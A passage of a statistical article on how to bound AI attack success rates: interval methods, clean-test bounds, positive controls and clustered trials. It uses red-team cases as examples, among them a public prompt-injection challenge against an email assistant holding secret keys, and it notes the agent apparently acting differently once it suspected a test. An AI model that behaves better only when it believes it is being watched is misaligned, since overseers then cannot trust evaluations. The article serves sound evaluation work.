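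The running example falls in one of these ranges of poor coverage. If the true rate is 1.5%, a test of 200 attempts produces three successes on average. The Wald interval for one success ends at 1.48%, just below the true rate, and the method's coverage at that rate is only 80%.

The problem also affects more common events. With 100 trials, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. At a true rate of 50%, where the normal approximation should work best, coverage was 95.3% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40.

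Textbooks usually add a warning, such as that the expected numbers of successes and failures should both be at least 5. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from 11 popular texts and found them inadequate. Even with very large samples, coverage can fall to about 87% when the expected count is 5, and to under 93% when it is 10. Testers also can't check the expected count, because it depends on the unknown true rate.

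### What the coverage studies found

Agresti and Coull averaged coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%, giving each equal weight. These are their results for nominal 95% intervals:

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Mid-P | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
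| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.5% |

The Wilson interval's average coverage is close to 95% even with five trials. At every sample size reported, its coverage is also closer to 95% than the Clopper–Pearson interval's over more than 90% of the range of true rates.

However, average coverage over the whole range is a poor guide to coverage at rates near zero, which are the concern of most attack tests on well-defended systems. With 100 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage falls to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.2%. Agresti and Coull give this little weight because coverage is below 90% over only 0.2% of the range, but a system with a true rate of 0.17% falls in that part of the range. They also averaged coverage with more weight on low rates and got similar results, though the mean rate under that weighting was still 10%.

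This weakness of the Wilson interval matters less for safety purposes than it seems, because the interval misses the true rate by being too high. With one success in 100 attempts, its lower limit is 0.18%. If the true rate is slightly lower, the system looks a little worse than it is, and the upper limit is still above the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues reached the same ranking in the simulation that produced the 92.5% coverage figure for the textbook Wald interval at 100 trials, which is very close to Agresti and Coull's 92.2%. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Across five random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level at every sample size. Wald intervals fell well short of it in small tests and were wider than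 they needed to be for the coverage they achieved.

The simulation also included the *bootstrap*, a popular general-purpose method. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled rates as the interval. Even with the 10,000 resamples per test that Bowyer and colleagues used, coverage was well below the stated level.

If the original test has no successes, every bootstrap resample has none, so the interval is 0% to 0%, as with Wald, no matter how many resamples are drawn. At a true rate of 1% with 100 trials, bootstrap coverage therefore can't exceed 63%. For 3 successes in 200 trials, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 3.5%, which again includes a rate of zero, even though that is impossible after three successes.

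Bowyer and colleagues found the same defects in real results. They computed intervals for several language models on a 20-question test of tool use, and some of the textbook intervals had zero width or extended past 100%.

The simulation has the same limitation as the averages, since it drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%. The team also tried other distributions, including one centred on about 17%, and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. With the other distributions, the uniform prior made the Bayesian intervals somewhat too wide in small samples, but less so as the number of questions grew. None of these tests focused on rates near 1%. For rates that low, the direct calculation above is better evidence, and it is even less favourable to the Wald interval.

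### Guaranteed or average coverage

Everyone in this literature rejects the Wald interval, but they don't agree on what should replace it. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, and its coverage is usually higher. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are designed to average about 95% coverage, and their coverage falls below that at some rates.

Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials and Agresti–Coull for larger samples, where the three perform similarly and Agresti–Coull is the simplest. Agresti and Coull would use Wilson in practice and their own method for teaching. They argue that most people who use statistics take "95%" to describe how a method performs on average over many problems, not in the worst case. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*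 (2021) suggests that methods for a proportion shouldn't try to guarantee coverage at all.

Several of the statisticians who commented on Brown and colleagues' article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as just as bad as too little. They also questioned how much longer an interval must be to guarantee coverage, since other exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. One of these, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, is shorter on average than Wilson's with 25 trials and a true rate below 10%.

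Those shorter intervals also have odd properties. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that a 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval need not lie inside the 95% one from the same data. He keeps to the Clopper–Pearson interval and calculates that it is, on average, longer than the usual large-sample interval by about 1/n, or half a percentage point with 200 trials. To get an average length of five percentage points when the true rate is 5%, a tester needs 329 trials, while the large-sample formula gives 292.

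The two sides also disagree about how far to trust the binomial model. Thulin observes that, unlike most statistical models, it can accurately describe how the data arose, which makes an exact method reasonable. Brown and colleagues concede this for some applications, but reply that most models are only approximately true, so a guarantee of "at least 95%" coverage is approximate anyway. Their reply is partly persuasive for attack tests, because people choose the prompts and judges make mistakes. Still, doubts about the model are a poor reason to accept a further shortfall in coverage that the tester could avoid.

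A safety bound fails when the true rate is higher than the bound. This table takes each method's one-sided 95% upper bound for 3 successes in 200 attempts and gives the chance that a new 200-attempt test would produce a bound below the true rate. That chance jumps as the true rate rises past the bound in the table, because a test with three successes then also produces a bound that is too low.

| Method | Upper bound | Chance of a miss, true rate just below it | Chance of a miss, true rate just above it |
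|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.83% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 3.69% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Jeffreys | 3.48% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The Jeffreys bound's chance of missing the true rate averages close to the intended 5%, but it is higher for some true rates and lower for others. Clopper–Pearson's chance of a miss never exceeds 5%. That limit matters to a developer deciding whether to release one system, because the system has a single true rate, and the Jeffreys bound could have an 8% chance of missing it despite the average. In exchange, the Clopper–Pearson bound is looser by about a third of a percentage point.

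The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice for a claim such as "the true rate is below 4%". Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals. Brown and colleagues argued for average coverage mainly for two-sided intervals, where an error at one end can offset an error at the other. In their reply to the commentators, they say that Wilson isn't accurate for each side separately, and that one-sided accuracy may matter when people read the limits separately.

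The Wilson interval suits a descriptive estimate better. A benchmark table may list rates for dozens of systems and attack types, with true rates that vary widely, and readers mainly want intervals that are neither too short nor too long across the table. Agresti and Coull measured average coverage, which is close to what these readers need. If the rates in the table are all very low, Wilson's coverage will vary more, but in large samples it stays at about 92% or higher as long as the expected number of successes is at least one.

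### Choosing and running a method

| Purpose | Method | Result for 3 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the true rate is below a limit | One-sided Clopper–Pearson | at most 3.8% |
| Describe a measured rate | Wilson | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| Two-sided interval with guaranteed coverage | Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| Give a probability for the true rate | Bayesian, with the prior stated | 0.4% to 3.9% (Jeffreys) |
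| Calculate by hand | Agresti–Coull | 0.3% to 4.5% |

The table omits Wald and bootstrap intervals because they have poor coverage at low rates and no advantage that makes up for it.

SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing, covers most of these. In SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci*, the default method is "exact", meaning Clopper–Pearson.

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

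k, n = 3, 200
result = binomtest(k, n)

result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")   # 0.0051 to 0.0432
result.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")    # 0.0031 to 0.0432

# One-sided 95% upper bound (Clopper-Pearson)
one_sided = binomtest(k, n, alternative="less")
one_sided.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact").high   # 0.0383

# Bayesian intervals: uniform prior, then Jeffreys prior
beta(k + 1, n - k + 1).interval(0.95)         # 0.0054 to 0.0430
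beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5).interval(0.95)     # 0.0042 to 0.0395
```

SciPy also offers "wilsoncc", the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. There is little reason to use it, because Agresti and Coull found it about as conservative as Clopper–Pearson and it lacks a proven coverage guarantee. statsmodels can compute Agresti–Coull intervals, but testers have to specify that method because the default is Wald.

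## What a test with no observed failures shows

Suppose a tester sends a model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, and the model refuses them all. The observed attack success rate is 0%. But a model that complied with one such request in 1,000 would still refuse all 520 requests 59% of the time. A *clean* test, meaning one in which no attack succeeds, rules out only true success rates high enough that at least one attack would almost certainly have succeeded.

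### The exact bound and the rule of three

With a true rate of p, n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound U is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero successes. For 0 in 520 it is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, is easy to calculate mentally. It slightly overstates the exact bound, so it is conservative.

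| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Exact bound as odds | Bayesian bound, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 1 in 34 | 1.90% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1 in 67 | 0.95% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 1 in 174 | 0.369% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 1 in 334 | 0.192% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 1 in 3,339 | 0.019% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0030% | 1 in 33,381 | 0.0019% |

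Software often returns the upper end of a two-sided interval instead, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 0 failures in 520 trials, that is 0.71%.

The rule became popular through medicine. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred", Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication in a procedure, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

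Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit one of the 1983 examples. A contrast agent, which makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the result gives very little reason to switch.

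### Zero successes and the prior

The usual vague priors give nearly the same answer when there are plenty of successes, but different answers when there are none. A uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or about 3/(n + 1), as though the tester had run one more clean trial. The Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n. For the 167 patients, the bounds are 1.8% and 1.1%. Winkler and colleagues show that other symmetric priors, with even more weight near 0% and 100%, can make the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

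The Jeffreys bound of about 1.9/n is roughly a third lower than 3/n, but a system whose true rate is just above 1.9/n would still show no failures in about 15% of tests. The 3/n bound is needed to keep the chance of falling below the true rate to at most 5%, whatever that rate is.

Winkler and colleagues prefer not to use vague priors. The uniform prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is implausible for a contrast agent. They suggest a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without an event, the upper bound is then 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

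The distribution they fitted, a Beta(0.042, 27.96), is more extreme than that sounds. It gives even odds, before anyone has treated a patient, that the risk is below about one in 700 million. Few doctors would accept those odds, and the low bound depends on them. With no successes in the data, the result depends mostly on the shape of the prior near zero, and people have poor intuitions about that shape.

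Their other warning, that using the upper bound as a best guess can do harm, is easier to accept. One author's daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000. Taking the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their own estimate of the rate gave about 5%. The bound is a deliberately high figure for the false-positive rate, so using it made her chance of having the disorder look too low.

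### Planning a test by its bound

The same formula, solved for n, gives the number of clean trials needed to push the bound down to a chosen rate p:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so testers concerned with very rare failures use methods that extrapolate from other measurements.

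A 299-trial test supports the claim only if it produces no failures, and even a system that meets the target can easily produce one. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the target, the test has only a 22% chance of producing no failures. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true rate of about 0.017%, almost 60 times lower than the target.

It is often wiser to plan for one successful attack than for none. With 473 trials, a single success still gives an upper bound below 1%, and a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the plans beforehand, because someone who starts with 299 trials, sees one success and then extends the test to 473 has two chances to pass. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass that procedure 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92% rather than the claimed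 95%.

### Tested inputs and deployed inputs

These bounds apply only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states formally that observing no failures in n draws from one distribution places no upper bound on the failure rate under a different distribution. The system's failures could all be among inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use.

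Suppose 95% of the attacks a system will face resemble the 520 in the test, and 5% are of a kind nobody tried. The clean test bounds the success rate for the tested kind at 0.57%, but the rate for the untested kind could be anything up to 100%. The bound on the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.57% + 5%, or about 5.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested kind. Ten times as many trials of the tested kind would lower it only to about 5.1%.

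VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. If the attempts were independent, this gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate in that environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, about 12 times that bound. Both results could be accurate because they come from different settings.

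Kaur tried to measure the gap for chat models by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the queries came from ordinary use and attack prompts ought to look different from ordinary queries. The benchmark prompts need to be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

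### Six thousand emails and no leak

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a much larger test with no observed failures. Irarrázaval set up an email assistant named Fiu, using the agent software OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6, and invited the public to make it reveal a file of secret keys. Fiu's defence was a few lines of instructions. The challenge's website, HackMyClaw (2026), offered $1,000 to the first person to extract the file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody extracted it.

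The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%. This does not show that a hostile email has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to theft from an assistant like this one.

The emails weren't separate trials. Fiu checked its inbox every hour at first and later every three hours, so it read many attacks together. A commenter in hentrep's Hacker News thread *HackMyClaw* (2026) predicted that this would make a subtle request for the secret much easier to spot among twenty crude ones. Irarrázaval found that this had happened and changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. The total of 6,000 includes emails from before and after the change.

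At around email 500, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Emails congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News were another clue. Another commenter noticed from the public log that Fiu had begun to classify almost all its mail as attacks, including messages it would earlier have classified as friendly greetings. Irarrázaval conceded in the thread that hundreds of suspicious emails probably put the agent on alert. A real attacker's email would instead arrive among ordinary mail, such as invoices and newsletters.

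Some of the emails may barely count as trials. In an earlier account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval wrote that after a few hundred attacks the agent started skipping emails that looked similar to earlier ones, and had to be restarted several times. Skipping emails offers some defence, but people would not keep an assistant that skipped their ordinary correspondence.

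The instruction not to reply is harder to judge. Fiu could send email but had instructions not to do so without its owner's approval, so an attacker had to overcome that restriction as well as the one protecting the file. Irarrázaval argued in the thread that this was realistic, since most such assistants would run that way. That defence is fair if the claim is about assistants with the same instruction. But the instruction also meant that people whose attacks failed got no reply and couldn't adjust. Irarrázaval considers an exchange of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 one-shot attempts, and the challenge tested almost no exchanges of that kind.

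The choice of n is also doubtful. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which is closer to one trial than to 20. Counting people instead of emails gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, but doesn't fix the other problems.

Most of these problems made Fiu harder to fool than an assistant with a normal inbox, so 0.05% is probably too low, and no formula can correct it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. The two results don't contradict each other, because Opus 4.6 is a newer model and the tasks were different, but they show that zero successes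 in one contest is weak evidence about what would happen in another.

Irarrázaval was less worried about prompt injection afterwards, but still would not trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. The data support only the narrower conclusion of Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these attacks, that 6,000 failed attacks do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

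### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur also asks how much a test with no observed failures should change the view of someone undecided between two rates, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction.

The answer is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the elevated rate is true divided by its probability if the acceptable rate is true. For a clean test it is

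Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds on the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. After 520 trials without a failure, Λ₀ is 0.073 if the elevated rate is 1% and the other rate is 0.5%. Someone who started at even odds should now give the elevated rate a 7% chance. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

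To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a tester needs about −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) clean trials. Halving the odds takes 138 trials when the elevated rate is 1% and 13,862 when it is 0.01%. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds, and who considers wrongly approving a system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying one, should require τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

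Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. By the same formula, a test of that size with no failures can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because the true rates for the worst categories are largely unknown.

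The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and money may not be the tightest constraint. Irarrázaval's challenge cost a little over $500 for 6,000 emails, or about eight cents each, so a million trials at that price would cost some $80,000. Finding a million independent attacks is much harder. There is a real limit, but it depends at least as much on the supply of different attacks as on the cost of running them.

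Kaur then compares a clean test with a test in which exactly one attack succeeds. The likelihood ratio for one success is

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

Here are both ratios for 520 trials:

| Elevated rate against acceptable rate | Clean test multiplies the odds by | One success multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
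| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. At lower rates, one success is stronger evidence than the clean test, which becomes almost no evidence as the rate falls. The clean test is stronger at higher rates, a point Kaur makes in response to people who dismiss benchmarks.

The corrective is less striking than it sounds. In the first row, one success also favours the acceptable rate, because 520 trials should produce about five successes at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Kaur notes that this happens whenever the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing rate. The clean test therefore outweighs a success that favours the elevated rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, both results favour the acceptable rate, and zero successes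 favour it more strongly than one does.

The 50% improvement also matters, but much more for one half of the argument than the other. In this table, the acceptable rate varies, while the number of trials stays at 520 and the elevated rate at 0.1%.

| Acceptable rate | Clean test multiplies the odds by | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | One success multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
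| 0.09% | 0.95 | 6,925 | 1.05 |
| 0.05% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 770 | 6.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.60 | 700 | 60 |

Kaur's pessimism about clean tests holds even if the alternative is a system that never fails. A clean test would then multiply the odds by 0.59, and halving them would take 693 trials. An alternative more ambitious than a 50% improvement can therefore cut the required number of trials by half at most. But the weight of a single successful attack depends almost entirely on the chosen alternative. One success is weak evidence against an acceptable rate of 0.05% and close to a refutation of a rate of 0.001%. For severe failures, where the acceptable rate is usually far below half of the feared one, Kaur's default makes one success look much less alarming than it should.

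Whether the system can produce the harmful output at all is a separate question from how often it does. One success that other people can reproduce practically settles it, but a test with no failures is very weak evidence that the system can't, since a system that produces the output once in a million tries will nearly always pass.

### Positive controls

A clean result can mean that the system is strong or that the attacks were weak. To tell these apart, a tester can run the same procedure on a system known to have the weakness, which is called a *positive control*. In Kaur's notation, q₁ is the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n clean repetitions the likelihood ratio is

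Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If an expert campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time (q₁) and acceptable ones 10% of the time (q₀), one failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth. A fixed set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 trials without a success to cut the odds as much. If q₀ is 85% instead, the campaign breaks acceptable systems nearly as often as unsafe ones, and five failed attempts lower the odds less than one failed attempt by the first campaign. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that an attack is a good test.

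A positive control estimates only q₁. Kaur admits that q₀ is harder to measure, because that requires a system already known to be acceptable. The control may also mislead if the system under test, unlike the control system, behaves better when it suspects a test, as Fiu may have done.

The email challenge had no positive control. Irarrázaval would like to repeat it with weaker models, which could supply one. If the same emails, read one at a time, extracted the file from a weaker model, that would show that at least some of the attacks can work. If they failed there too, the 6,000 failures against Opus 4.6 would be very weak evidence that it resists effective attacks.

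Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5 is better in this respect. With *auto mode*, which screens incoming material and blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. Attacks in the same test could clearly work, since they succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 81 of the 129 scenarios.

Even so, the upper bound for 0 in 129 is 2.3%. (Counting each of the 1,290 attempts as a trial would give 0.23%, but the attempts aren't independent.) If 1% of such scenarios were breakable, a test of this size would still find no failures 27% of the time. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes well beyond this evidence. Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one broken scenario in 129, which isn't meaningfully different from zero, so the safeguards probably account for much of the result. The control shows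 only that the attacks could defeat an unprotected model. To learn whether they would have found a flaw in auto mode itself, Anthropic would need to try them on a version with a known flaw.

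## Allowing for repeated runs and related prompts

Suppose a tester runs each of 20 scenarios ten times and gets 3 successful attacks in 200 runs. The binomial methods treat all 200 runs as independent. But if the system reliably resists a scenario, later runs of it will almost certainly fail like the first and add very little evidence. Running 200 different scenarios once each would reveal much more about how the system handles attacks in general.

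A *cluster* is a group of trials whose outcomes are related. Repeated runs of one scenario form a cluster, and so can prompts that share a template, a trick or an author. When clusters are the same size, clustering doesn't bias the observed rate, but it makes the ordinary confidence interval too narrow.

### The design effect

The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. If scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, and the average over all scenarios is p, then

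ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p)).

The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if every scenario is equally vulnerable, and 1 if each scenario's attack either always works or never does. It also determines how often a successful attack will work again. If the average success rate is p, then after one success, another run of the same scenario succeeds with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 2% and ρ = 0.5, that is 51%.

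Each run has variance p(1 − p), and any two runs of the same scenario have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of successes in m runs is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the scenarios are independent of one another, their variances add up, so the variance of the total count is the binomial variance multiplied by the term in brackets. This term is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*:

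design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 runs then give as much information as about 105 independent runs, and the standard error is √1.9, or about 1.4, times the binomial standard error.

A tester can adjust an interval approximately by dividing the numbers of successes and trials by the design effect and putting the results into the Beta formula for Clopper–Pearson. For 3 successes in 200 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound rises from 3.8% to about 5.3% if ρ is 0.1, and to about 10% if ρ is 0.5.

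Extra runs eventually stop helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, however large m becomes. Twenty scenarios with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to at most 40 independent trials.

### How closely related trials agree

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for AI agents on two tests of ability: GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times on each question. Values of ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. GPT-5 with web search had a ρ of 0.63 on GAIA's 26 hardest questions. At that value, 1,664 runs (64 per question) give about as much information as 41 independent trials.

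Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high ρ as good because it means the agent behaves consistently. That is reasonable for someone choosing an agent, but a high ρ also means that repeated runs add little precision. The confidence interval formula they recommend divides by the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent. For GPT-5 on those 26 questions, this would make the standard error more than six times too small.

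Their formula for dividing up a fixed budget is sounder. If the true rates vary between n tasks with variance σ_b², and the results of single runs vary within a task with variance σ_w², then T runs of each task give an average with variance

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

With nT fixed, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In their example, running 100 tasks four times gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times. The example assumes a ρ of about 0.83, higher than any value they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at ρ = 0.5. Testers still need repeated runs to estimate the within-k rate, or when they have no more scenarios.

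Different prompts can be related too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for clusters with ordinary ones, using results from Anthropic's models on three tests of ability. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns here are calculated from Miller's ratios.

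| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / ordinary error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

Attack prompts are often variations on a few ideas, so they probably have the same problem. Kaur calculates that the 520 prompts in AdvBench are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but this assumes the trials are approximately independent. Ruling out that rate takes 299 independent trials, so a design effect above about 1.7 would leave too few.

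Even a low ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each scenario is attempted many times. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. The estimated ρ is only 0.07, because even in that scenario 92.5% of attempts failed. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is 15, so the 2,800 attempts provide about as much information as 187 independent ones.

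Setting the temperature to zero, as some testers do to avoid variation between runs, doesn't solve the problem. If the system gives the same answer every time, ρ is 1 and further runs add no information. Miller also shows that the change can shift the average score, so the test no longer measures the system at its normal setting.

### Rerunning successful jailbreaks

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how often jailbreaks that have succeeded once succeed again, using four published attack methods on five open-weight models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count a jailbreak as successful, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

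The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that the judge always gave the same verdict on the same response. The drop therefore came from inconsistent judging, and it isn't evidence that the models often resist the same jailbreak on a second try. We can't tell much from it about how consistently the models themselves behave, and the results may not carry over to commercial systems with more safeguards.

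The study's Wilson confidence intervals don't account for clustering, because they are computed as if 1,000 prompts with five attack runs each were 5,000 independent trials. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. Another passage describes an evaluation set of only ten prompts, which would make the problem much worse.

### Methods for clustered results

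The Opus 5 computer-use result is a hard case for any method, because only one scenario gave way. These are 95% intervals for it:

| Method | Observed rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring clusters | 0.54% of attempts | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Clustered standard error | 0.54% of attempts | −0.5% to 1.5% |
| Resampling whole scenarios | 0.54% of attempts | 0% to 1.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson with the effective sample size | 0.54% of attempts | 0.01% to 2.9% |
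| One result per scenario, Wilson | 7.1% of scenarios | 1.3% to 31.5% |

The simplest remedy is to reduce each scenario to one result, whether any attempt succeeded, and use an ordinary binomial method on those results. This needs no estimate of ρ and still works when no attempt succeeds in any scenario. However, it estimates the within-k rate, not the rate per attempt. A tester who wants the rate per attempt can keep only the first run of each scenario and discard the rest. Either way, the summary hides how much results varied between runs, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* lists as a common fault in reporting repeated runs. Publishing the number of successes for each scenario avoids this.

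*Clustered standard errors.* Social scientists developed this method, and Miller set it out for language model tests. It adds to the ordinary squared standard error a term for every pair of results in the same cluster:

SE² = SE_ordinary² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j within a cluster.

Here s_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the observed rate. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ and allows for clusters of different sizes. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements it for tables of test results.

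The resulting interval has the Wald interval's faults. It is 0% to 0% when there are no successes, and its lower limit is below zero when only one scenario is broken.

*Resampling whole clusters* means using a bootstrap that draws scenarios, with all their runs, instead of individual runs. It preserves the correlation within each scenario but, like the ordinary bootstrap, gives an interval of 0% to 0% if no attack succeeded. In the Opus 5 case, 35% of resamples leave out the one broken scenario, so the interval includes zero.

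*Beta-binomial models.* These assume that the scenarios' success rates follow a Beta distribution with mean θ and *concentration* d. The larger d is, the closer the rates are to θ, and ρ = 1/(1 + d). Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the probability of k successes in m runs:

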